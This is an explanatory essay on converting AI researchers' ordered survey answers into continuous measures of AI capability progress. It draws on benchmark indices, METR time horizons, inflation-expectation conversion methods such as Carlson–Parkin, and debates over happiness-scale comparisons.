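# Measuring AI capability progress from expert survey answers

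## What the surveys try to measure, and why it is hard to observe

Surveys of AI researchers and AI company staff are one source of evidence on how quickly AI is improving. Respondents judge, for instance, whether progress is faster or slower than it used to be, or whether a model could do the work of a junior researcher, often by choosing from a few ordered answers. Economists have turned similar answers into continuous series for expected inflation, and other social scientists have done the same for happiness and for how democratic a country is. These methods could also be applied to AI, with the same known problems.

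The surveys try to measure the capability of AI systems, meaning how difficult and how varied the tasks are that these systems can carry out. Nobody observes capability directly. The usual substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that yields a score, but benchmarks leave a good deal of capability unmeasured.

### What outsiders miss

A company may test a new AI model and use it in its own research for months before releasing it to the public. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, got an unusually close look at this delay in 2026, when its researchers spent eleven weeks examining data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that the researchers learned of there, whose training ended between July and October.

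Counting such models changes the estimate of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's own earlier figure was 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to new models that the company had not yet launched. The difference is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval around the higher figure is 1.5 to 2.8. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the newsletter writer Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and argued that the acceleration appears only if one counts the internal models.

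Even after METR visited Anthropic, the public had little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that most research happens inside the laboratories, which makes its pace hard for outside observers to judge.

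The gap may widen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. But of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to do AI research, only half expected the models to stay internal, and in 10 interviews people said the need for revenue and investors pushes companies toward release.

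Public models are hard to measure too. As the research institute Epoch AI explains, a benchmark separates models only while they score somewhere in the middle. Two models that both score 0% may differ enormously, and so may two that both score 100%. Epoch AI puts the usual time until a benchmark fills up at one to three years, and it can go faster. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

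A more basic problem, which no new benchmark would fix, is that capability has no unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the scale, but ten more points on a benchmark may reflect a small improvement at one end and a huge one at the other. Lewis argues that scores can rank models, but showing that progress is exponential or has stalled requires a scale with equal steps, which does not exist.

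### Two public yardsticks

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from results on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that every model *m* has one capability *C* and every benchmark *b* has one difficulty *D* and one slope *α*, and that

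$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with slope 2, a model one unit better scores 88%, two units better 98%, and three units better 99.8%. So equal steps in capability produce ever smaller steps in the score, which is saturation in numerical form.

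Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark. If some models were tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and others on 2 and 3, the shared benchmark lets all of them be placed on one scale. The fit doesn't determine the zero point or the size of the unit, since shifting or stretching all the numbers wouldn't change any predicted score. Ho and colleagues set both by fixing the values of one benchmark, WinoGrande. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. On the public index, which is scaled differently, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which had come out thirteen months earlier.

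ECI orders models rather well, but the equal spacing of its units comes from the assumed S-curve, so it does not really answer Lewis. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". A single number also does not show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images.

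METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they need. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time to find where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance at each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

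Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because, by early 2026, the task suite had few tasks left that the latest models could not do, as METR (2026) explained in its notes on the suite. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update introduces much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI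 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, and difficulty for a machine need not rise in proportion to those hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for models from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

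The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But both measures rely heavily on tasks with a clear right answer. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like this as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI does in real work. The tasks and the grading differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap between 16 hours on the benchmark and two to four hours at OpenAI is hard to explain by grading alone.

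### Latent variables, ordinal answers and thresholds

Suppose an office has no thermometer, and the manager asks the staff every morning whether the room is too cold, comfortable or too warm. The temperature is a **latent variable**, a quantity that nobody observes and that people have to infer from its effects. Each reply is an **ordinal answer**, which means the categories have an order but nobody knows how many degrees lie between them. A **threshold** is the temperature at which a person switches from one answer to the next.

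Ann switches from "too cold" to "comfortable" at 19 degrees and Ben at 22. At 20 degrees they disagree, although they sit in the same room, and if it warms to 21 neither changes their answer. With a hundred colleagues whose thresholds are scattered between 17 and 23 degrees, each degree of warming changes some people's answers, so the share who say "too cold" falls gradually and can be used as a continuous series. The method can fail if the thresholds move. If everyone has got used to a chilly office by February and switches two degrees lower, complaints drop even though the heating hasn't changed.

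In AI surveys, capability corresponds to temperature, and a researcher's threshold is how capable a model must be before they say, for example, that it could replace a junior colleague.

### Level, speed, acceleration and uplift

Surveys of AI progress try to measure at least four things, including level, speed and acceleration. The **level** is how capable systems are at a given time. For example, Anthropic has asked its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. **Speed** is how much the level rises in a year. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers with twenty years in AI what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time. **Acceleration** is the change in speed. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers.

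**Uplift** is the factor by which AI raises a worker's speed or the value of their work. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up rather than lose their best coding agents for three months. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or, in answer to a second question, 40% of the team's staff. Uplift can grow while the level of capability stays the same, because people learn to use the same model better.

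Ho and colleagues' capability scores quantify all of these except uplift. GPT-5's level was 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. When the researchers looked for a break in the trend, they found a speed of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. Acceleration is the hardest of these to establish. In simulated data with no acceleration, their procedure still detected it 38% of the time on average.

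The question "is progress faster than last year?" is about acceleration, and the answer carries no information about the level. Take three laboratories with invented capability scores:

| Laboratory | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly gains | Correct answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 122 | 10, then 12 | faster |
| B | 150 | 160 | 172 | 10, then 12 | faster |
| C | 100 | 120 | 135 | 20, then 15 | slower |

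Staff at A and B give the same answer, although B is 50 points ahead of A. Staff at C answer "slower", although C has overtaken A.

Someone who wanted the level from such answers would have to add them up twice, first from accelerations to speeds and then from speeds to levels. If *a* is the acceleration in each year, the level after *T* years is

$$C_T = C_0 + T s_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,a_t$$

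The starting level *C*₀ and the starting speed *s*₀ must come from another source. Errors also accumulate. If respondents overstate acceleration by the same amount every year, after five years the estimated speed is too high by five times that amount and the estimated level by fifteen times.

Without a unit, two researchers can also give different but correct answers about the same progress. Suppose the time horizon goes from 2 hours to 4 in one year, and from 4 to 8 in the next. A researcher who thinks in hours sees a gain of 2 followed by a gain of 4, and answers "faster". A colleague who thinks in doublings sees one doubling each year and answers "the same".

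### What a survey could add

Surveying laboratory staff is useful mainly because they work with models nobody else can see. They can also judge work that is difficult to score automatically. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, a judgment that requires people who know the work. Surveys are also cheap, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, count them among the most straightforward ways for companies to compare how far AI has automated safety research and capabilities research.

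For the answers to count as measurement, respondents would have to know the models they judge and answer from that knowledge. If they all just repeat what the same benchmark chart shows, their answers add nothing to the chart. The answers would also have to rise with capability and depend little on other things that change at the same time, such as enthusiasm about a coming stock-market listing. Respondents' thresholds for giving each answer would have to stay the same over time, or the survey would need an **anchor**, a fixed item or an outside measurement that ties answers from different dates to one scale. Averaging removes more error the more independent respondents' errors are, so it removes little among colleagues who talk to each other all day.

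The effort respondents put into their answers also matters. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had given their answers little thought and partly because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

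The ECI and METR's time horizon are the obvious outside measurements for checking a survey. They help least with unreleased models and tasks longer than METR can reliably score, which is where a survey would be most useful. Researchers would first have to show that a survey series is reliable on public models, then extend it beyond them on the assumption that respondents keep using the same standards.

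As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an index that converts AI researchers' answers on ordered scales into a continuous measure of capability or its rate of change. Chan and colleagues propose staff surveys as a regular metric, but list question design and a fixed schedule as future work.

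## Price expectation surveys and the basic conversion formulas

Most methods for turning worded survey answers into numbers come from economics, where researchers long ago faced this problem in measuring expected inflation. People's price expectations affect the wages they ask for and the loans they take out, but expectations leave no record of their own, so economists ask about them. *Survey Expectations* (Pesaran and Weale, 2005), a long review of this work, identifies a 1944 study of American consumers by the Department of Agriculture as the first systematic attempt to do this. The University of Michigan now runs that survey. The Ifo Institute in Munich began asking manufacturers about future prices and output in the late 1940s, and the Confederation of British Industry has done the same since 1958.

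Many of the questions ask households or firms only whether they expect prices to go up, stay the same or go down. Some surveys asked for numbers, such as the one the journalist Joseph Livingston started in 1946, but his respondents were practising economists. Pesaran and Weale suggest that other people answer more readily in words than in numbers, and that a more precise answer need not be more accurate. The drawback is that a central bank wants expected inflation as a percentage, but these questions give only the share of respondents who chose each answer.

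The survey question "Will prices go up?" is about speed, because inflation is the rate at which the price level rises. Some surveys instead ask whether the inflation rate will rise, which is a question about acceleration. The same formulas apply to both questions, but one formula works less well for acceleration.

### The balance statistic

The simplest conversion is the **balance statistic**, the share answering "up" minus the share answering "down". If 60% of respondents say "up", 30% "the same" and 10% "down", the balance is 50. The statistician Anderson used it in 1952, and the econometrician Henri Theil worked out a justification for it the same year. *An evaluation of business survey indices for short-term forecasting* (Vermeulen, 2014) describes it as the common way to publish business surveys and the one that forecasters traditionally use. Gallup's weekly index of economic confidence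 works similarly, averaging scores of 1 for "getting better" and −1 for "getting worse", according to *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses* (Munro and Ng, 2020).

To see when the balance equals the average expected change, suppose that people who answer "up" expect a rise of α percent on average, that people who answer "down" expect a fall of β percent, and that everyone else expects no change. With *U* and *D* for the shares answering "up" and "down", the average expectation is

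$$\bar{x}=\alpha U-\beta D$$

If α and β both equal *k*, this becomes *k*(*U* − *D*), which is the balance times a constant. So the balance tracks the average as long as the typical expected rise and the typical expected fall are the same size and that size doesn't change over time. If *k* is 5%, a balance of 50 means an expected inflation rate of 2.5%.

The sizes do change, most of all when inflation does. Suppose the 60% who say "up" come to expect a rise of 10% instead of 5%. The average expectation goes from 2.5% to 5.5%, but the balance stays at 50 because nobody has changed their answer. The balance also has a ceiling. Once almost everyone expects prices to rise, it stays near 100 however much higher their expectations go. An AI survey in which almost everyone answered "faster" would hit this ceiling too, and would then be no more useful than a saturated benchmark.

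### The Carlson–Parkin method

In *Inflation expectations*, a study of Britain, Carlson and Parkin (1975) used the two shares separately instead of only their difference, which lets the typical expected change vary from one survey to the next. Their method became the standard.

Carlson and Parkin assumed that each respondent expects some price change *x* and has a smallest change *d* that they think worth mentioning. Respondents answer "up" if *x* is at least *d*, "down" if it is −*d* or lower, and "the same" if it lies in between. The thresholds −*d* and +*d* are assumed to be the same for everybody, while the expectations vary from person to person and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Economists want to estimate *m*, the expected inflation rate.

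The share answering "down" is then the part of the bell curve to the left of −*d*. Everyone except those answering "up" lies to the left of +*d*. In symbols,

$$D=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d-m}{s}\right),\qquad 1-U=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, spread 1) that lies below a given value. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ takes a share and returns the value. Applying the inverse to both equations gives two numbers that come straight from the survey:

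$$a=\Phi^{-1}(D)=\frac{-d-m}{s},\qquad b=\Phi^{-1}(1-U)=\frac{d-m}{s}$$

Subtracting *a* from *b* removes *m* and leaves *b* − *a* = 2*d*/*s*. Adding them removes *d* and leaves *a* + *b* = −2*m*/*s*. Solving for the two unknowns,

$$s=\frac{2d}{b-a},\qquad m=-d\,\frac{a+b}{b-a}$$

For the survey with 60% "up", 30% "the same" and 10% "down", *a* is Φ⁻¹(0.10) = −1.28 and *b* is Φ⁻¹(0.40) = −0.25. Their difference is 1.03, so *s* is about 1.95*d* and *m* about 1.49*d*. If people ignore price changes smaller than 2%, expected inflation is about 3%.

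The next table has three invented surveys with the same balance.

| Up | Same | Down | Balance | Mean *m* | Spread *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 5% | 50 | 1.17*d* | 1.32*d* |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 50 | 1.49*d* | 1.95*d* |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 50 | 4.31*d* | 6.30*d* |

The mean in the last row is nearly four times the mean in the first. If only 10% of a bell curve lies between −*d* and +*d*, the curve must be very wide, and for 70% of it to lie above *d*, its centre must be far to the right. This inference is reasonable if everyone uses the same thresholds, but if the respondents in the last survey just disliked giving a noncommittal answer, the high mean is an artefact.

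The spread *s* measures disagreement between respondents, not how unsure each of them is, although people often confuse the two. If everyone's best guess is 5% and everyone thinks 0% and 10% are also quite possible, *s* is zero. *Uncertainty and Disagreement of Inflation Expectations* (Zhao, 2021) uses a more elaborate model to estimate both disagreement and individual uncertainty from households' worded answers.

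Carlson and Parkin's model is a simple **ordered probit**, which uses thresholds to divide a normally distributed latent variable into answer categories. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (Wieditz, 2024) describes the general version, which allows any number of answers and lets the mean depend on the respondent's age, job or anything else the survey records. Wieditz also points out that the position of zero cannot be determined from the data, which was also true of Ho and colleagues' capability scores. Carlson and Parkin put zero exactly halfway between the two thresholds, which makes sense for prices because zero change has a meaning there. The unit *d* remains unknown.

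With three possible answers, the model can fit any set of shares in which none is zero, because there are two free shares (the third is whatever remains) and two unknowns, *m* and *s*. The survey therefore can't show that the model is wrong. Five answers, say with "sharply up" and "sharply down" added, give four free shares, and a single *m* and *s* usually cannot match all four if the thresholds are fixed. Pesaran and Weale treat this as a drawback, because the analyst must let the thresholds change from survey to survey. It could equally be an advantage, since a poor fit shows that something in the model is wrong.

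The formulas fail when a share is zero. If nobody answers "down", *a* is minus infinity. As the "down" share shrinks towards zero, *m* tends to *d* and *s* to zero, whether 60% or 90% of the others say "up". An analyst can replace the zero with a small share, but the estimated mean then depends heavily on the share chosen. With 90% answering "up", a "down" share of 1% gives a mean of 3.45*d*, and 0.1% gives 2.42*d*. If nobody answers "the same", *a* equals *b* and the formulas divide by zero.

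Zero shares are rarely a problem in a survey of thousands of households, but they will be in a panel of 25 experts, where one person is 4% of the sample. Small samples are risky even without zeros. Pesaran and Weale cite simulations by Löffler (1999) in which the sampling error was considerable even though the assumed distribution was correct. In the 60/30/10 example, the estimate is 1.49*d*, and the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.18*d* with 1,000 respondents, ±0.56*d* with 100, and ±1.1*d* with 25. The true margins are wider because, as Munro and Ng note, people's beliefs about the economy are correlated.

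### Setting the scale with official figures

To get a percentage out of 1.49*d*, somebody has to say what *d* is. Carlson and Parkin assumed that over the whole period people's expectations were right on average. Write *q* for the mean in units of *d*, so that *m* = *dq*, and π for the official inflation rate that people were trying to predict. Then

$$\hat{d}=\frac{\sum_t \pi_t}{\sum_t q_t}$$

The balance can be scaled in the same way. Sorić, Lolić and Mačkić describe a version by Batchelor from 1986, which multiplies the balance by the sum of past inflation rates over the sum of past balances. Here are both, for three invented years:

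| Year | Up / same / down | *q* | Carlson–Parkin | Scaled balance | Official inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.49 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3% |
| 2 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 0.54 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 3 | 75 / 20 / 5 | 2.39 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4% |

The official rates add up to 9 and the values of *q* to 4.42, so *d* is 2.04 percentage points. The two methods hardly differ in these years because the shares move together as they usually do. They diverge in cases like the 70/10/20 survey.

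Both estimated series average exactly 3%, like official inflation, but the formula for *d* guarantees this, so the match isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate. If the official rates had come in the order 4, 3, 2, *d* and all the estimates would have been the same, and the averages would still have matched. Only the ups and downs can be compared with the official figures, because *d* just stretches the series.

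Scaling in this way also makes it impossible to find that people are systematically wrong, which is one of the more interesting findings a survey could produce. If households expect 2% every year and inflation is always 3%, the procedure makes *d* 1.5 times its true value, and the households appear to have been right. Likewise, if AI researchers always overrated progress, scaling their answers to a benchmark series would hide the error. Systematic error need not be a sign of carelessness. As Pesaran and Weale explain, a person for whom guessing too low is worse than guessing too high does well to report a high forecast.

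*Assessing the Rationality of Survey Expectations* (Breitung, 2008) found another weakness. The estimate of *d* becomes very imprecise if the quantity averages close to zero, because the formula then divides one small number by another. If the official figure averages 0.1 and *q* averages 0.05, *d* is 2, but if a slightly different sample of respondents had lowered the average of *q* to 0.02, *d* would be 5. This matters little for price questions because inflation is usually well above zero. It matters for questions about acceleration, where ups and downs may cancel out over the years. Breitung's data were of this type, since they recorded whether financial experts expected the inflation rate to rise or fall.

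### Pesaran's regression

In 1984 M. Hashem Pesaran proposed a method that went back to the equation behind the balance statistic, in which the average is α*U* − β*D*, and estimated α and β from the data. The method uses no bell curve and no explicit thresholds.

The regression method requires a survey that also asks about the recent past. The analyst regresses official inflation in each past period on the shares of firms reporting that prices rose or fell, which gives the α and β whose predictions come closest to the official figures. The analyst then applies the same α and β to the shares that *expect* a rise or fall. If α were 6% and β 3%, the 60/30/10 survey would give 0.6 × 6 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3%. The method still works when a share is zero, and a survey with five answers has more coefficients. Pesaran also allowed the relation to be curved.

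The balance statistic is the special case in which α equals β. There is some support for this assumption in data on firms' own prices. Pesaran and Weale report findings from a European Central Bank research network that about 60 of every 100 price changes were rises and 40 were falls, and that the average rise was very close in size to the average fall.

Applying an α estimated on reports of past changes to expectations is harder to defend. French and German firms answer "no change" more often when asked to predict their output or demand than when later asked what happened. The economist Marc Nerlove had a good explanation: unforeseen shocks push outcomes away from zero in both directions. If he is right, the average change is probably larger among firms that report a rise than among firms that expect one, so an α estimated on reports would be too large for expectations.

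Pesaran's method and Carlson and Parkin's are more closely related than they look. Breitung showed that the regression is what the threshold model becomes if expectations are spread evenly over a range instead of following a bell curve. Suppose they run evenly from *m* − *h* to *m* + *h*. The share above *d* minus the share below −*d* then works out as *m*/*h*, so

$$m=h\,(U-D)$$

If the width *h* stays constant, the balance statistic is exactly proportional to the mean. If *h* varies, it can be calculated from the share answering "the same", which equals *d*/*h*. For the 60/30/10 survey, *h* is *d*/0.3 and the mean is 1.67*d*, compared with 1.49*d* under the bell curve.

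A later variant reverses the regression. Cunningham, Smith and Weale argued in 1998 that the errors are mainly in the survey, since respondents misperceive or misreport, so the shares should be the dependent variable. Noise in an explanatory variable makes its estimated effect too small, so they regressed each share on the official figure and then solved for the official figure. The two free shares give two estimates of that figure, which they averaged with more weight on the more precise one. In 2002 Mitchell, Smith and Weale extended the method by sorting British firms' answers by each firm's previous answer. This improved the fit, and they found signs that a firm's thresholds depend on its previous answer.

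### Testing the assumptions

A price series built by Carlson and Parkin's method depends on the assumptions that expectations follow a normal distribution, that the thresholds are the same for everyone, equally far from zero and constant over time, and that expectations are right on average.

The bell curve is the assumption that matters least. With the 60/30/10 shares, the mean is 1.49*d* under a bell curve, 1.45*d* under a logistic distribution and 1.32*d* under the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, and scaling to official figures removes part of that difference. In *Quantifying the qualitative responses of the output purchasing managers index*, Vermeulen converted the monthly answers of purchasing managers in the United States and the euro area into growth rates of industrial output, and got very similar estimates with uniform, logistic and Laplace distributions. Lolić and Sorić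 (2018) ran 2,688 versions of the method on inflation expectations in the euro area. The choice of distribution improved the forecasts only slightly, while the assumption of unbiased expectations and the number of answer categories made a large difference.

The thresholds are another matter. Suppose that people answer "down" at −*c* and "up" at +*d*, with *c* and *d* different. For the 60/30/10 survey, the mean becomes

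$$m\approx 0.25\,c+1.25\,d$$

so an error in the upper threshold does five times as much damage as an equal error in the lower one. If people shrug off a 2% rise but notice a 1% fall, expected inflation is 2.7%. If it is the other way round, it is 1.7%, from identical answers.

Thresholds that move over time are worse, because they create false trends or hide real ones. If a few years of high inflation raise the smallest change that people consider worth mentioning from 2% to 3%, then 60/30/10 means 4.5% where it used to mean 3%, but the converted series stays flat. In 1995, Smith and McAleer modeled thresholds with both lasting and temporary shocks, and their model did better than the version with fixed thresholds. Kanoh and Li had reached a similar conclusion about Japanese inflation expectations in 1990, using a different model whose parameters could change over time.

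A more direct test is to ask the same people for an answer in words and a number, convert the words to numbers, and compare the two. Breitung and Schmeling (2013), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, did this with stock market forecasts. The converted answers correlated surprisingly weakly with the forecasters' own numbers. Breitung and Schmeling attributed this mainly to thresholds that were asymmetric and changed over time, and only in small part to differences between forecasters. They concluded that questions answered in words may not be very useful for obtaining numerical forecasts, and suggested changes to the design of such surveys.

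This is the most discouraging result in the literature for anyone who wants to convert AI researchers' verbal answers into numbers. Stock returns can be measured without dispute, yet the respondents' converted answers still did not match their own numerical forecasts. But stock returns are a hard case because they vary far more than consumer prices, and the size of rise that respondents consider noteworthy may well vary with them.

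*Quantifying survey expectations* (Lahiri and Zhao, 2015) ran a comparable test on households in the Michigan survey, which asks about inflation both in words and in numbers. It found strong evidence against every assumption about the thresholds and against unbiased expectations. Unlike Breitung and Schmeling, it also rejected the assumption that everyone has the same thresholds. The two findings could both be right, because a test on a large sample of households can detect differences too small to distort the average much, and households probably vary more than stock market forecasters.

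Lahiri and Zhao then corrected the method by using a hierarchical ordered probit, which lets thresholds vary with respondents' characteristics, and by replacing the single scale for the whole period with one that changes over time. Their estimates tracked the households' own numbers well across quite different periods. An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying Heterogeneous Survey Expectations* (2013), used answers from 1979 to 2012 and found that the new model improved most on the old one in the 2008 recession. It also found that re-estimating the scale on a moving window of years gave significantly more accurate results than assuming unbiased expectations over the full sample.

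So conversion can work, at least for household inflation expectations. But much of the improvement comes from recalibrating the scale repeatedly, which economists can do because a statistics office publishes a new inflation figure every month. Researchers who converted answers about AI could recalibrate in the same way on public models, but not on models that a laboratory keeps private, and evidence from price surveys indicates that scales change over time.

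Survey questions with numerical answer categories require fewer assumptions. Since April 2004, Japan's monthly consumer survey has asked households to place expected price changes in one of seven categories whose boundaries are partly numerical. According to *Measuring Inflation Expectations Using Interval‐Coded Data*, this removes the need to assume a bell curve, fixed symmetric thresholds or unbiased expectations. The seven shares of answers sum to 100%, so six are independent, which is enough to estimate up to six quantities each month, including the range of price changes that people treat as no change. An AI survey could do the same for any quantity with a unit, for example by asking whether the length of the longest task a model can reliably finish has grown by less than 50%, grown by 50% to 100%, or more than doubled in the past year.

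## Happiness surveys and what ordered answers cannot establish

Answers to price surveys are easier to convert into numbers than most, because inflation has a unit and official figures to check the answers against. Happiness has neither, but researchers still compare its average across countries, years and social groups, often using answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Economists disagree about how much these comparisons can show. The same problem applies to AI surveys, because AI capability has no unit either.

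### Why an average depends on the scale

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that ordered answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. An answer shows only which thresholds a person's happiness lies between. If a researcher stretches parts of the latent scale without changing its order, and moves the thresholds to match, everyone still gives the same answer. The answers therefore fit every such scale equally well.

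Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in two groups, with mean 1 and spread 2 in group A, and mean 1.5 and spread 1 in group B. People answer "low" if their happiness is below 0, "high" if it is above 1, and "middle" if it is in between. We then replace every value *x*, including the thresholds, with *e*ˣ, so the thresholds become 1 and about 2.7.

| | Group A | Group B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
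| Low / middle / high | 31% / 19% / 50% | 7% / 24% / 69% | |
| Mean, original scale | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Mean, exponential scale | 20.1 | 7.4 | A |
| Median, original scale | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Median, exponential scale | 2.7 | 4.5 | B |

The shares in the first row are the same on both scales, but the group with the higher mean changes. Group A is more spread out, so 6.7% of its members lie above 4 on the original scale, compared with 0.6% of group B. On the exponential scale, each of those people has a value of at least 55, which raises A's mean a lot. The median is the value of the person in the middle, and stretching the scale doesn't change who that is.

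A milder stretch is enough to reverse the means. If *x* becomes *e*ᶜˣ, a group with mean *m* and spread *s* has the new mean

$$\exp\!\left(cm+\tfrac{1}{2}c^2s^2\right)$$

and the two groups tie when

$$c=\frac{2\,(m_B-m_A)}{s_A^2-s_B^2}$$

which is 1/3 here. With any larger *c*, group A is ahead. If the group with the higher mean also had the larger spread, a researcher could reverse the order by stretching the bottom of the scale instead of the top. Bell curves keep their order on every scale only if their spreads are exactly equal, and a test on real data can reject that but never confirm it.

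Without assuming a bell curve, it is even harder to tell which group has the higher mean. With three possible answers, group A is certain to have the higher mean only under three conditions, which real groups hardly ever meet: nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one.

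### Nine findings about happiness

Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings in the online appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. None of the comparisons met the condition for a ranking without assumptions. When they assumed that happiness follows a bell curve, they rejected equal spreads wherever they could test for them. They looked for the *c* that would reverse each finding. To show how extreme each reversal was, they compared the resulting happiness distribution with American incomes and wealth, which are so lopsided that the mean lies at the 74th percentile for income and the 80th for wealth.

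If happiness follows a bell curve, an extra percentage point of unemployment lowers average life satisfaction in European countries 1.73 times as much as an extra point of inflation. Stretching the top of the curve mildly (*c* = 0.375) makes the two effects equal, while stretching the bottom instead raises the ratio to about 2.1. If happiness is as lopsided as wealth, unemployment appears to make people happier, though the evidence for that effect is statistically weak.

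Country rankings were just as unstable. Among 59 countries, Nigeria came first when Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale strongly, and last when they stretched the bottom. But Uzbekistan stayed between second and eighth, and Iraq was always in the bottom ten.

By their count, scales no more lopsided than American wealth reverse or eliminate nearly all of the nine findings. The exceptions are that disabled people are less happy than others and that married women are happier than unmarried ones. However, some findings count as eliminated only because they lose statistical significance. For example, American women's happiness has fallen relative to men's since the 1970s, and a slight stretch of the scale (*c* = −0.35, where the minus sign means the bottom is stretched) makes this trend statistically insignificant. Reversing the trend requires *c* = −4.7, which is far more lopsided than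 wealth.

These calculations all assume that everyone uses the same thresholds. Researchers can test this assumption when a survey has at least four possible answers, and Bond and Lang rejected it every time they tested it.

### How extreme the scale has to be

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that many of these reversals are either impossible or implausible. Most happiness researchers score the answers 1, 2, 3 and average the scores, but someone who doubts that the steps are equal can use 1, 2, 10 instead. Kaiser and Vendrik proved that new scores can reverse a comparison between two groups only if one group has the larger cumulative share (the share at or below a given answer) at one point on the scale and the smaller at another. With three answers, one group must have a larger share of its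 people at both the bottom and the top.

In the example, group A has more people answering "low" and fewer answering "high" than group B, so B is ahead under any scoring that gives higher answers higher scores. A's lead on the exponential scale comes entirely from differences among people who answered "high", which the survey doesn't record.

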